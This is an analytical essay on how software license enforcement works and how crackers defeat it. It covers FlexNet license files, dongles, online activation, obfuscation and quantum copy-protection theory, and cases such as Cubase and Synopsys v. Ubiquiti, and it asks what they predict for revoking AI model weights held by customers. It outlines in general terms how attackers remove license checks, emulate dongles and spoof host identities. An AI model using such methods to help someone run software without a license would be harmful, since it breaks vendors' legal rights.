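# How long software copy protection and license enforcement have held against crackers, and what that predicts for revoking AI model weights

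## How software licenses are enforced on a customer's machine

Software license enforcement uses technical measures to control who can run a program after the vendor has delivered it. Anyone who has a program's files can copy them for almost nothing. Vendors of commercial software therefore build in a license check, which is code that tests whether this user or machine is allowed to run the program. They have also added license servers, hardware keys, online registration, and anti-tamper code that makes the check hard to find, understand or alter. Digital rights management (DRM) is the general term for such technical limits, including those on films, music and books. AI developers face the same problem when they deliver a model to run on a customer's own computers.

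### From purchase to launch

Suppose an engineering firm buys a design program for one workstation. Along with the program it receives a license, a short record of what it has paid for. Many makers of professional software build theirs on FlexNet Publisher, a license manager from the company Revenera. A FlexNet license typically sets out which functions and versions the customer may use, how many copies may run at once, on which systems and for how long, according to Revenera's *Overview of Licensing*. One of the sample licenses in Revenera's *Node-Locked Licenses Using Hostid* fits on a single line:

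`FEATURE f1 sampled 1.000 31-dec-2020 uncounted HOSTID=17007ea8 SIGN="<...>"`

This line permits any number of simultaneous uses of version 1.000 of the function f1 until the end of 2020, but only on the machine with the identifier 17007ea8. "Sampled" is the vendor's label. The last field holds a digital signature. In a typical scheme, the vendor computes it from the rest of the line with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the vendor. The program contains the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. If the customer changes 2020 to 2030, the signature no longer matches the line.

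The whole sequence then runs as follows:

1. The vendor writes the license, signs it and sends it to the customer.
2. The customer installs the program and the license, and starts the program.
3. The license check reads the license and verifies the signature with the public key.
4. The check reads the machine's identity from its hardware or operating system and compares it with the identifier in the license.
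5. The check compares today's date and the program's version with the limits in the license.
6. If everything matches, the program opens. Otherwise it shows an error and exits.

A license tied to one machine in this way is node-locked. FlexNet calls the machine identifiers hostids, and Revenera's *Hostids for Supported Platforms* (2026) notes that they can differ between types of system. The vendor acts only in the first step, and everything after that happens on equipment the customer owns.

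### License servers, dongles, activation and periodic checks

A firm with two hundred engineers may want fifty licenses that any of them can use. The vendor supplies a license server, a program that runs on one of the firm's own machines and counts the licenses in use. According to the FlexNet administration guide that Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, provides to its customers, the firm sends the identity of that machine to the vendor, who normally locks the licenses to it. Each engineer's program then checks with the server instead of checking a local license. Flexera's *Background Information about Concurrent Licensing* describes how the program requests a license, the server checks one out if any is free and sends back permission to run, and the program returns the license on exit. An engineer who needs to work away from the network can borrow a license for a fixed number of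 days. If the vendor's component on the server stops, every user loses the license, but programs already open do not suddenly stop running.

A dongle is a small device that plugs into the computer, and the license is tied to it instead of to the computer. The program runs only if it finds the dongle, so the customer can move the license to another computer by moving the dongle. *ECAKP* (2011), a paper on software protection, lists the drawbacks for the vendor as hardware and shipping costs, delivery times and the work of managing the dongles.

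Activation uses an exchange of messages instead of a shipped device. The program, or a license server acting for many programs, sends the machine's identity to the vendor and receives a license for that machine. FlexNet stores this license in encrypted "trusted storage" on the machine. If the machine has no network connection, the customer and vendor can exchange the messages by other means. A customer who replaces the machine can return the license and activate it on another, if the vendor allows it.

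After a one-time activation, the vendor can't see what happens to the program, whereas a periodic online check repeats the exchange for as long as the program is in use. Microsoft 365 Apps, the subscription version of Word, Excel and related programs, sends a hardware identifier at activation and then contacts Microsoft's licensing service once a day. According to Microsoft, the contact must succeed at least once every 30 days for the programs to stay fully functional. For Windows and some editions of Office, large organizations can instead handle both activation and renewal through a server they run on their own network. These activations last 180 days, and each computer tries to renew every seven days.

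### Four ways such a system fails

Someone can run a program without permission by forging a license. Older products often accepted any serial number that satisfied a formula inside the program, so outsiders who worked out the formula could generate their own numbers. Signed licenses prevent this unless the private key leaks, but a signature alone does not stop a customer from using a genuine license twice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a proposal by Petrie for licenses that AI chips would need in order to operate. In that proposal, a signature blocks counterfeits, a rising license number blocks the reuse of old licenses, and a fixed device identity blocks the use of one license on many chips. All three defenses depend on secure memory in the chip, since an attacker could otherwise replace the stored public key.

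Instead of altering the license, an attacker can remove the check. The signature protects the license from alteration, but not the code that verifies the signature, which sits on the customer's disk. A copy of a program with its check removed or disabled is called a crack. Once one person has made a crack, other people can run it without a license or any skill.

An attacker can also leave the program intact and imitate whatever the license check relies on, such as a license server or a dongle. The imitation returns the same responses as the real one, so the program opens normally. This kind of bypass is harder when the real server or dongle holds a secret that the imitation lacks.

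An authorized user can leak software without any technical attack, by passing on a valid copy together with whatever it needs to run. *A Cost Effective RFID Based Customized DVD-ROM to Thwart Software Piracy* (2009) classes the sharing of licensed copies as end-user piracy, along with disabling copy protection and illegally generating key codes. The difference between sharing and cracking matters to vendors because stronger anti-tamper code does not stop a customer from sharing on purpose.

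Security researchers call a person with full control over the system on which the software runs a man-at-the-end attacker. In *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2024) assume that practical protections cannot stop such a person completely. The realistic aim is to delay the attack and limit what it yields until it is no longer worth carrying out. An executive of Denuvo, which sells anti-tamper software for games, likewise told GamesIndustry.biz that no product is uncrackable and that the company's goal is to protect initial sales. De Sutter and colleagues also point out that attackers look for the path of least resistance. An excellent signature scheme therefore adds little protection if the code that checks the license is exposed.

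### Preventing copies, expiry and revocation

Vendors use the same machinery for three purposes, and a lock can serve one of them well and another badly.

Preventing copies means stopping a program delivered to one customer from running for anyone else, as node-locking and dongles do. Neither method limits how long the original customer can use the program, so a customer whose license has no end date can use it indefinitely. Revenera's *Publisher-Defined Required Keywords*, for example, specifies that a license never expires if its date field contains the word "permanent".

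Expiry stops the program on a date the vendor chose before delivery. It needs no network connection, because the date is in the license and the computer has a clock. But the customer controls that clock, so expiry is weaker on an isolated machine than it may look.

Revocation is the vendor's ability to stop a delivered copy from running, against the customer's wishes and at a time the vendor chooses. New United States restrictions on sales of chip-design software to China in 2025 showed how this differs from expiry. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) cites a source at a Chinese chip design company who said that software from Cadence and the Calibre tool from Siemens could no longer be downloaded. That cut off new copies and updates but did not stop installed copies from running. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025),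 relaying the Chinese outlet Mydrivers, reports that Synopsys, the third large supplier, signs contracts of two to three and a half years and issues a new license key each year, so Chinese customers could keep using its tools at least until their contracts ended. The same account describes customers using the tools afterwards without maintenance, which is hard to reconcile with keys that lapse every year. If the keys carry expiry dates, a vendor that stops issuing them gets something close to revocation, with a delay of up to a year.

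The behavior of a program on a machine with no outside connection depends on its own code, the files beside it, the clock and whatever the customer types. The vendor fixed the code and the license before delivery and controls none of the rest, so it cannot later order the copy to stop. To revoke the copy, the vendor must either rely on the delivered program to keep running its license check and acting on the result, or still hold something the customer needs.

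FlexNet's SUPERSEDE keyword shows how much the first condition demands. According to Revenera's *Optional Publisher-Defined Keywords*, a license line with this keyword makes earlier lines for the same function ineffective, but only if the new line is in the license file. A customer who wants to keep the old rights therefore has a reason not to install it. A periodic check works better for the vendor because the program needs fresh permission to keep running, so a customer who blocks the vendor's messages loses the program. When an administrator removes a user's license for Microsoft 365 Apps, the installed copies enter what Microsoft calls reduced functionality mode, and a copy that never reconnects does so within about 30 days. A crack can defeat this design too, by removing the check.

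Some vendors have remotely disabled a customer's software during a payment dispute. In 1990 Logisticon, a small California firm, did this to the cosmetics company Revlon, which had stopped paying for its inventory software and complained that it had never worked properly. The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990) describes how Logisticon used a phone link and access codes to disable the software in the early hours of October 16. According to Revlon's lawsuit, two of its national distribution centers shut down for three days. Revlon could not resume operations until Logisticon restored the software on October 19. Pinsent Masons' *Address risk of software and data 'lock out' in supplier contracts* describes a more recent case, in which a High Court ruling in London left the car dealer Blade Motor Group without access to its customer records system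 after the supplier had locked it remotely. Both customers depended on the software for daily business. Logisticon's method also relied on surprise, because a customer who expected the call could have unplugged the phone line.

A vendor can stop a program by withholding permission to run it, but only if the program's license check is intact. To stop a cracked program as well, the vendor must withhold something the program needs to work, such as a calculation that runs on the vendor's own server or a key to data that the customer has never been able to decrypt. This protection ends once the customer obtains a usable copy of what was withheld.

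### How to measure the life of a lock

The usual measure is time to crack, the time from a product's release to the first publicly available crack or bypass. Its advantage is that it reflects real attackers and real products. Laboratory evidence is thinner. De Sutter and colleagues surveyed 571 papers on obfuscation, which means making code hard to understand, and found that only 20 presented experiments with people performing tasks. They also found that the field has no accepted method for measuring how strong a protection is.

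Estimates of time to crack can be biased in either direction. A product that nobody has broken has no end date, so it drops out of any average of crack times. Suppose crackers break one of five products after 10 days and another after 40, while a third is still unbroken after only 20 days on sale and the last two have held for a year. The average time to crack is 25 days, though two of the five have lasted more than fourteen times as long. Statisticians use survival analysis to include the unbroken products. At each crack, they multiply the estimated share of surviving products by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of products broken at that age and n is the number that had reached that age unbroken. At day 10 this gives 4/5. At day 40 only three products remain under observation, so the estimate is 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53 percent. The method assumes that products leave the sample for reasons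 unrelated to how close they were to being broken. If vendors tend to withdraw a protection when they expect a crack soon, the estimate is too high.

Private cracks make copy protection appear to have lasted longer than it did. A group that breaks a program for its own use, or to sell access quietly, has no reason to announce it, so the crack may become public much later or never. This bias is probably small for popular games, where crackers want credit, and large for specialized software with a few valuable users.

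Protection on unpopular products also looks stronger than it is. If nobody has tried to crack a program, ten years without a crack is evidence of low demand. Survival time is measured from release, even if nobody starts work on a crack until much later, so a product that is eventually cracked may have gone unattacked for most of that time. A fair comparison of two protection schemes needs products that attackers wanted about equally, and such pairs are hard to find outside a few markets.

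### The question for AI models

A current AI model consists mostly of model weights, the numbers that its developer obtained through training. Anyone with the weights, ordinary software and computers large enough to hold them can run the model. A developer may deliver weights to a customer's data center, perhaps because the customer will not send confidential data elsewhere, and later want to stop them from running because the contract has ended, the customer has misused the model or the developer has discovered a danger in it. Stopping them is revocation in the strict sense, and some suppliers already offer a remote shutdown for models in customers' hands. Because the weights are data, any license check has to be in the software or hardware around them, and a customer who obtains a plain copy can run it with other software that has no check. The developer also has a harder standard to meet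 than a game publisher, for whom a few months of delay may be enough. The lock has to hold until the developer revokes the weights, which may still be valuable or dangerous by then.

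## What theory says about locks that run on the attacker's computer

A crack removes a license check, but it cannot supply a key, file or calculation that the program lacks. The attacker has to obtain or rebuild whatever is missing, and how hard that is depends on what the vendor withholds and how much the attacker can observe. An attacker who controls the processor can read every instruction of a delivered program and pause it at any moment to inspect its memory.

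### Three small cases

Suppose a program that calculates how much load a bridge can carry has everything it needs on the customer's disk, and its license check supplies only a single bit, a yes or no that decides whether the calculation starts. An attacker who makes the program continue as it would after a "yes" has the whole product. The vendor can slow the attacker by disguising the check, repeating it in a hundred places or adding code that looks for alterations, but the attacker still has the whole calculation on disk.

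Now suppose the vendor ships the calculation encrypted and sends a 128-bit key with the license. Skipping the decryption would leave an attacker with unreadable instructions, and guessing the key would mean searching about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. This protection lasts only until a licensed customer first runs the program. The processor can only execute decrypted instructions, so they must be in memory, and a customer who controls the machine can save them. After that, the program is no better protected than one with only a license check. To make the attack harder, some vendors use white-box cryptography, which hides a key inside the code that uses it.

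In a third design, the vendor keeps one step of the calculation, such as the formula for metal fatigue, on its own server. The program sends measurements and gets results back. If the vendor cuts the connection, the program can't complete the calculation unless the attacker reproduces the missing step. How hard that is depends on how much the server's results reveal. If the program only ever needs results for 1,000 grades of steel, a customer can record all 1,000 while the license is valid and use them forever. If the formula draws on a large private database and every query is new, old results are of little use. A server that merely replies "yes" gives no such protection, because the program is still relying on a bare check.

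### Perfect obfuscation

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, formalizes the goal of scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody can separate a purely local lock's check from the rest, and proves that no general method achieves it.

Their obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger and slower. O(P) should also be a "virtual black box", which means that its code gives the owner nothing beyond what a sealed machine would. For every efficient attacker A who reads the code and answers a yes-or-no question about it, there must be an efficient simulator S that does about as well by only feeding inputs to P and reading the outputs:

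|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ε

Here S^P stands for S with input-output access to P, and ε shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the size of P.

The counterexample works because one program can take another program's code as input. Let α and β be random secret strings of 128 bits each. Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed C to D and get a 1. Anyone who has only sealed machines running C and D has no code to feed in and can only guess. After a trillion guesses, the chance of having seen anything but zeros is below one in 10²⁶, so the sealed machines hide the difference between C and a program that always returns zeros, while the code reveals it.

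Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which most cryptography relies), they build a family of programs whose complete source code anyone can recover from any equivalent version, in time roughly quadratic in the program's running time. Someone who can only choose inputs and see the outputs learns practically nothing.

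The theorem shows only that no single method can protect every program. It doesn't provide a way to deobfuscate an arbitrary program, and the efficient recovery works only on programs constructed to permit it. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived and leave open the possibility that some weaker kind of unintelligibility could be useful for software protection. An expert may take an afternoon or a year to find the license check in a particular accounting package, and the proof doesn't help predict how long it will take.

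Even a perfect black box would not let a vendor revoke software. The customer could copy the box. Ananth and La Placa (2020) point out in *Secure Software Leasing* that the customer could also obfuscate it again to get a copy that looks different but works the same. The customer also supplies the inputs, including the date and the machine's identity.

A black box would, however, make the check inseparable from the computation. The vendor could build the box to require a fresh signature on every input, and revoke the copy by no longer signing. This design still needs a server, but the server receives only a short fingerprint of each input and does none of the computation.

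### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, that their proof does not rule out. It requires that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. For years every construction relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction for all polynomial-size circuits that is secure if four older problems are hard. Two involve solving linear equations that contain errors, one concerns algebraic groups, and one concerns very simple generators of random-looking bits.

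Indistinguishability obfuscation gives the vendor more protection than its definition suggests. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts Goldwasser and Rothblum's result that, for efficient obfuscators, it is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation. This means the obfuscated program leaks no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job.

Even the best possible obfuscation may leak the secret. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, imagines a program that contains the key to someone's email but decrypts only messages about one project. The definition of best possible obfuscation protects the key if an equivalent program exists that does not reveal it, but a programmer who knew of such a program would have used it in the first place. Cryptographers have found indirect ways around this problem for many applications, though not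 for all. License checks have a related problem. The cracked program runs without a license and the original does not, so the two are not equivalent, and the definition does not directly settle whether an attacker can turn the original into the cracked version.

Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (2014) that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, black-box obfuscation fails for every family of pseudorandom functions whenever the attacker may hold certain side information. Security software commonly uses pseudorandom functions, so the failure extends beyond contrived programs.

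For now, these techniques are too inefficient for real products. Barak describes an early implementation that turned a circuit of 16 OR gates, a few bytes of logic, into 31 gigabytes. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed a major source of overhead but still described the technique as far from practical. The 2026 roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO*, an Ethereum Foundation project, aims at obfuscation for at least 64 bits, while a language model reads thousands of words at a time and computes with billions of weights.

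### Why nobody can prove that a file is gone

Suppose a vendor asks two customers to return or erase a program and prove they have done so. One complies honestly. The other copied the files to a spare disk the day before and now goes through the same steps with the original. The vendor receives identical messages from both, so it can't tell from the messages who kept a copy. A customer can prove possession of a file by answering questions about its contents, but there is no equivalent proof that a copy does not exist.

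Aaronson (2011), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, traces the problem to classical physics, which lets anyone who can read information copy it without limit. *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (2021) says that the return of software cannot be verified with classical information alone. The vendor can get around this only by inspecting all the storage the customer can reach, or by delivering the files only into hardware the customer cannot read. Model weights are ordinary files, so a customer's certificate of deletion is a promise that the vendor can back with contracts and audits.

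### Quantum copy protection and leasing

No physical process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. In 2009, Aaronson first proposed using this property to protect software. He asked whether a vendor could encode a function f in a quantum state that lets its owner compute f but not efficiently prepare more states that also compute f. The owner would have complete physical control of such a program, and it would not need a server.

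An attacker with unlimited computing power could search through all possible states, so security must depend on some problem being hard to solve. Copy protection also fails if a customer can learn f from its inputs and outputs, because the customer can then write a new program for it. Training an imitation on a model's answers is a rough counterpart for AI. Aaronson showed that every function that can't be learned this way can be copy-protected, but only relative to an oracle, an idealized device that anyone can query but not open. *More is Less* (2026) still proves its general scheme in an oracle model and offers the version without an oracle as a heuristic.

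Ananth and La Placa's formal definition of secure software leasing is close to a definition of revocation. The vendor generates a secret key and uses it to encode a program C as a quantum state. The customer computes C(x) by applying a public procedure, Run, to the state. When the lease ends, the customer returns the state and the vendor uses the secret key to apply a test, Check. The scheme is secure if no efficient customer can produce two states, possibly entangled, such that one passes Check and the other still computes C under Run. Leasing is weaker than copy protection because it only rules out extra copies that work with Run, much as a game publisher might worry only about copies that run on its own console.

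Ananth and La Placa also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that some unlearnable functions cannot be securely leased. Anyone with a working quantum program for one of these functions can efficiently convert it into an ordinary program, which can be copied. The result therefore also rules out a general method for copy-protecting every unlearnable function. Their own leasing scheme works for a narrow class of functions that includes password checks, which return 1 for one secret input and 0 for everything else.

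A later paper, *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (2025), shows how to lease keys for decryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom functions under standard assumptions. In *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026) removed one of the assumptions behind copy protection for a broader class of programs, though their result still assumes an obfuscator for quantum programs. A related technique, certified deletion, lets the holder of a quantum ciphertext prove that its contents are no longer recoverable. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) describes certified deletion as withdrawing access to data and leasing as withdrawing the ability to compute a function. None of these schemes covers a language model.

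Leasing also falls short of revoking a software license, because the customer has to cooperate. A customer who keeps the quantum state keeps a working program, and the vendor learns only that the state was not returned. Ananth and La Placa expect the vendor to penalize that customer under the lease agreement. Hardware is another obstacle, since laboratories could store quantum bits for a few minutes at most when Aaronson wrote.

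### One crack for everyone, or one for each copy

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers worked out what follows when people can share cracks easily. They assumed that some users will get any widely distributed product in a form that permits copying, that users will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. It follows that popular products leak however well the protection works against the average customer, because the outcome depends on the most capable attacker and how quickly copies spread. They called a system weak if attackers can use what they learn from breaking one copy to break all the others, and observed that attackers had broken every software copy protection deployed up to then.

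Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to products sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous buyers, and set aside industrial and military secrets. They also thought goods sold to corporations were less exposed, because corporations mostly try to stay legal. By that reasoning, weights delivered to a dozen companies under contract are less exposed than mass-market products. But weights, like music, are passive content. Biddle and colleagues thought protecting passive content was harder than binding a program to one machine, because it also requires the system to keep secrets.

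One defense is to make every copy different, so that a crack for one does not work on the others. *N-Version Obfuscation* (Xu, Zhou and Lyu, 2015) applies this idea to programs that talk to a server. It varies SHA-1, a standard function for computing a message's fingerprint, by changing which of four operations and four constants each of the 80 rounds uses. Each customer's program uses its own variant to attach a fingerprint to every request. The server stores a record of which variant belongs to which customer, so it can reject a tampered copy that someone has moved to another machine. In the paper's analysis, the time needed to break the whole system grows almost linearly with the number of versions.

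Linear growth is modest protection if attackers can automate the work after the first few copies. More importantly, the scheme depends on the server. If a program runs without one, a cracker can share the whole cracked copy, and it will work even for people whose own copies were built differently. Likewise, one customer's unprotected copy of a model's weights would work for everyone. Small differences between copies could still help the developer trace a leak, but Biddle and colleagues warned that someone with several copies can compare or average them to damage such identifying marks.

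### Delay and permanence

For software that runs alone on ordinary hardware, theory therefore predicts delay. An attacker needs time to understand a program and find its checks. No theorem sets an upper limit on that time or guarantees a useful minimum for commercial software, so the length of the delay is an empirical question that depends on the attackers' skill, interest and tools. To make protection permanent, the vendor must keep back something the program needs, either on a server or inside hardware that the customer cannot open. Xu and colleagues conjecture that full tamper resistance is impossible without trusted hardware. Hardware protection lasts only as long as the chip withstands its owner's attacks, and vendors of game consoles and pay television have tested that at scale.

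## License managers, node-locked licenses and dongles in professional software

Since the 1980s, makers of engineering, design and music software have mostly relied on license managers and dongles. Many of their customers are companies that sign contracts and can be sued, so they resemble future buyers of AI weights more closely than gamers do.

Ross Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of a security textbook, describes an earlier, cruder lock in a stock-control system that his employer sold to retailers in 1981. Every few months the screen showed a fault number and a request to phone technical support. The fault number was the customer's encrypted license serial number. If the caller claimed to be from that customer, support staff gave out a password that kept the system running for a few more months. If not, the company sent a salesperson. Anyone who understood the mechanism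 could have defeated it easily, but the caller was usually a junior clerk.

The vendor could stop any copy within months by refusing to issue the next password, but using that power could be a crime. Anderson recounts that in 1993 a court in England convicted a software company director in Scunthorpe under the Computer Misuse Act. The director had enforced payment of a disputed invoice through software that locked customers out of their data unless they regularly entered unlock codes.

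### How FlexLM grants a license

FlexLM, the license manager now called FlexNet Publisher, came out in 1988. Anderson dates license servers to the same year and describes them as a dongle shared by every machine on a company's network. One server could handle programs from several vendors, which mattered because different vendors' home-made protection often clashed on the same computer. Anderson says so many firms chose FlexLM partly because home-made protection was hard to get right.

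A license file for fifty shared copies of a program might look like this:

```
SERVER LABSERVER 03D054C0149B 27000
USE_SERVER
VENDOR sampled
FEATURE f1 sampled 1.000 31-dec-2027 50 SIGN="<...>"
```

The SERVER line gives the license server's name, its host identity and the network port it listens on. The design software company Autodesk uses the server's Ethernet address, a number the manufacturer assigns to each network adapter, as the host identity. USE_SERVER directs each engineer's program to get its permission from the server. The VENDOR line names the vendor daemon, a background program that counts licenses for one vendor's products. The FEATURE line permits fifty simultaneous uses of f1 until the end of 2027.

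The customer may change a few practical details, such as the server's name and port. The signature covers almost everything else.

Three pieces of software take part in each request. Two run on the server: a general manager called lmgrd, which is the same for all vendors, and the vendor daemon. The third is a client library that the vendor builds into the program itself, as the *FLEXlm End User Manual* explains. When an engineer starts the program:

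1. The client library finds the license file and reads the server's name and port.
2. It contacts lmgrd, which directs it to the right vendor daemon.
3. It requests a license for f1 from the daemon.
4. The daemon confirms that the license is genuine, belongs on this server, has not expired and has a copy free. It then reduces the number of free copies by one and grants the request.
5. While the program runs, the library and the daemon exchange short messages to confirm that the other is still there.
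6. When the engineer closes the program, the library returns the license and the daemon adds it back to the pool.

The vendor daemon runs on the customer's own computer, so the vendor can let a license expire but cannot withdraw one early. The design has changed little, and the *FlexNet Publisher 2023 R2 (11.19.4) License Administration Guide* still has sections on the same SERVER, USE_SERVER, VENDOR and FEATURE lines.

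### What signatures fixed

The calculation behind the last field did change. Early license managers used the same secret to create and check license keys. Because the customer's machine had to check keys, the vendor had to ship the secret hidden in the software's code. Anyone who recovered it could write licenses with any expiry date for every product that relied on it, including products they had never bought. Attackers wrote small programs called key generators that did this for people with no technical skill.

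Public-key signatures removed the need to deliver that secret. But vendors could not fix copies already in use, which kept accepting forged keys. As the table shows, the change protected little of the rest of the system.

| Part of the system | Attack | Effect of public-key signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the FEATURE line | Forging a license | Stop it, unless the private key leaks or the attacker also alters the program |
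| Host identity | Making a second machine report the identity of the licensed one | None, because the license is genuine |
| Vendor daemon | Altering or imitating it so that it grants every request | Little, because they protect the license file and not the daemon's replies |
| Clock | Setting the date back | None |
| License check in the program | Removing it | None |

Spoofing, the attack on host identity, works because an Ethernet address is only a number that the computer reports about itself. In one lawsuit by the chip-design software company Synopsys, the court found that the defendant had changed the addresses of 11 computers in the United States by hand. According to Internet Cases, a blog on internet law, the defendant had also obtained a crack from an Iranian piracy website and a key generator from a Chinese one.

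Vendors still find key generators, although these should not work against signed licenses. Some may be for products or versions that never used signatures. Others may work only with a crack that makes the program accept signatures from a different key.

Anderson calls removing the check a generic attack that works against most of these defenses. Hobbyists did it for sport and raced to put unprotected versions online soon after launch. Even paying customers often used those versions, because they were easier to back up and often more reliable. In Anderson's view, every vendor will eventually lose to "kids with debuggers" unless it keeps some critical code where customers cannot copy it.

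License managers survived anyway because large companies had reasons not to use cracks. Professional software often comes with technical support, which a company running a crack does not get. Anderson adds that cracking became harder as programs grew, and less attractive to large firms once vendors had sued a few of them. After Microsoft began issuing monthly security updates in 2003, running software that could not receive updates became a serious risk.

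### Dongles and emulators

The simplest dongles contained only a serial number. An attacker could defeat one with an emulator, which is software that imitates the dongle and returns the same number.

Most dongles used challenge and response instead. The program sends a number, the dongle transforms it using a secret, and the program checks the answer. If the program checks against a stored list of challenges and answers, an attacker can record the list and build an emulator from it. If it computes the answers itself, it must contain the secret, which an attacker can extract. A dongle that signs each challenge with a private key avoids both problems, since the program needs only the public key. An emulator then fails unless someone gets the private key out of the device, but an attacker can still crack the program by removing the check.

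Aladdin's HASP and Rainbow Technologies' Sentinel were two of the best-known dongle families, and both now belong to the French company Thales. Many software vendors bought the same models, so a flaw in one model could expose every program that relied on it. Later models replaced the makers' own secret formulas with standard encryption, which made emulators much harder to build.

The most expensive dongles performed part of the program's calculation, so an attacker had to reproduce that part, just as if it ran on the vendor's server. But a dongle's chip is far slower than the computer's processor, so the vendor can move only small calculations onto it, and the program must wait each time it calls the dongle.

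### Cubase

The German company Steinberg protected Cubase, its widely used program for recording and editing music, with a USB dongle from Syncrosoft, a copy-protection specialist. Sound on Sound, a music technology magazine, ranked the dongle second in popularity among music software makers, behind the iLok. An announcement carried by KVR Audio before February 2005 called the protection "among the most successful in the industry today".

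The lock on Cubase SX 3 appears to have held for about seven months at most. *Steinberg Cubase SX 3* (Wherry, 2004), a review of the new version, appeared in Sound on Sound in November 2004. By the middle of June 2005, musicians were arguing online about what crackers had found inside the software. The crack is usually credited to a group called H2O.

The group's claims drew attention because they concerned paying customers. *Steinberg's can of worms* (Alndln, 2005) relayed the claims that protection code was wrapped around 40 to 50 percent of the program and halved its performance. Alndln, a forum member with no programming background, did not vouch for the figures and proposed testing them by loading the same project in an old and a new version on identical machines. Other forum members reported no trouble with the dongle. The crackers also had an interest in making the protection look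 bad.

Some customers noticed delays. In *Version of Cubase that does not use the dongle*, a discussion on Steinberg's forum, one user recalled waiting three or four seconds after a single click while the program checked the dongle. Another wrote that versions SX2, SX3 and early releases of version 4 were "peppered" with dongle calls, and that the delays grew as projects became more complex.

Later versions seem to have held longer. A member of an audio developers' forum wrote in *Anti-Piracy* that crackers took more than a year to break version 5, and thought version 6 was still unbroken. In *Steinberg's dongle alternative coming*, a user claimed that nobody had broken Cubase since version 5, and that even that crack was not of a supported version. These are users' recollections, and they don't always agree. One participant in the Steinberg forum discussion insisted that outsiders had never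 compromised the company's programs.

If the recollections are roughly right, Cubase is a rare example of a popular program whose copy protection held for years on customers' own computers. Crackers probably didn't lack interest, since they had already put a great deal of work into earlier versions. However, musicians with a cracked copy of version 5 could keep using it, which would have reduced demand for a crack of version 6.

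Steinberg still gave up the dongle. It had bought Syncrosoft's technology and development team (Sweetwater, *Steinberg Acquires Syncrosoft*). Sound on Sound's *Steinberg to ditch the dongle* reported that the company later promised customers a "dongle-free" future, saying that protection should not restrict people who pay. One customer had complained of having to carry about 1,000 euros' worth of licenses on public transport to rehearse with a band. Cubase Pro 12, the first version without the dongle, uses online activation instead (Walden 2022, *Steinberg Cubase Pro 12*).

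### Missing timelines

Most professional software has even less of a documented cracking history than Cubase. No systematic dataset records release dates and crack dates, so nobody can calculate a typical time to crack for FlexLM products or for dongles. The available cases come mostly from famous cracks, lawsuits and forum posts, which overrepresent locks that failed. Cracks that were kept private bias the record the other way, because they leave some broken locks looking intact.

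### How much software runs without a license

Industry surveys instead measure how much unlicensed software people use. The best-known figures come from BSA, a trade association of software companies. According to its 2018 survey, 37 percent of the software on personal computers was unlicensed in 2017, with a commercial value of 46.3 billion dollars. eWeek's *Unlicensed Software Least Prevalent in North America* gives BSA's value for 2013 as 62.7 billion dollars, so that value fell by about a quarter in four years. North America had the lowest regional rate of unlicensed software in 2013, at 19 percent.

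BSA and the market research firm IDC estimate how many programs people have installed, then subtract the number that vendors sold, so small errors in the first estimate matter. Suppose people in a country have installed 1,000 programs and bought licenses for 630, leaving 37 percent unlicensed. If the survey overstates installations by a tenth, the estimated unlicensed share rises to about 43 percent.

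BSA's *Methodology* describes estimates for more than 110 national and regional economies, but a survey of consumers and employees in only 32 countries. For most economies, the estimate of installed software must therefore rely on something other than local respondents. The dollar value also does not measure lost sales, because many people who use a program for free would not have bought it at full price.

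BSA has an interest in a large estimate of unlicensed software. DW's *Unlicensed software a cyberthreat* (2018) calls it an advocate for the global software industry, and Anderson describes how BSA brought high-profile cases against companies that tolerated copying. In its press release (2018), BSA used the survey to urge businesses to find and remove unlicensed programs.

Some newer piracy figures come from vendors that collect reports from software in use. Revenera combined such data with BSA's results in its piracy statistics for 2018, and concluded that unlicensed use is widespread even in leading organizations. Revenera sells both FlexNet and a service that detects unlicensed use, so it profits if vendors believe that their licenses are being ignored. Its data can show that a particular organization is running unlicensed copies, but not what share of all copies is unlicensed, because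 copies that never connect are not counted.

Neither source gives much evidence of how well license managers work. BSA's rate covers home computers as well as offices and mixes cheap programs with expensive ones. It also counts copies that people made by sharing a serial number, without cracking the software.

### Synopsys v. Ubiquiti

In February 2017 Synopsys sued Ubiquiti, a California maker of networking equipment. *Synopsys Says Ubiquiti Used Software With Counterfeit Keys* (Greene, 2017) reported the main allegation, that Ubiquiti had used chip-design software thousands of times without paying for a license. Synopsys said that a Ubiquiti executive had used key codes from hacker websites and encouraged employees to do the same.

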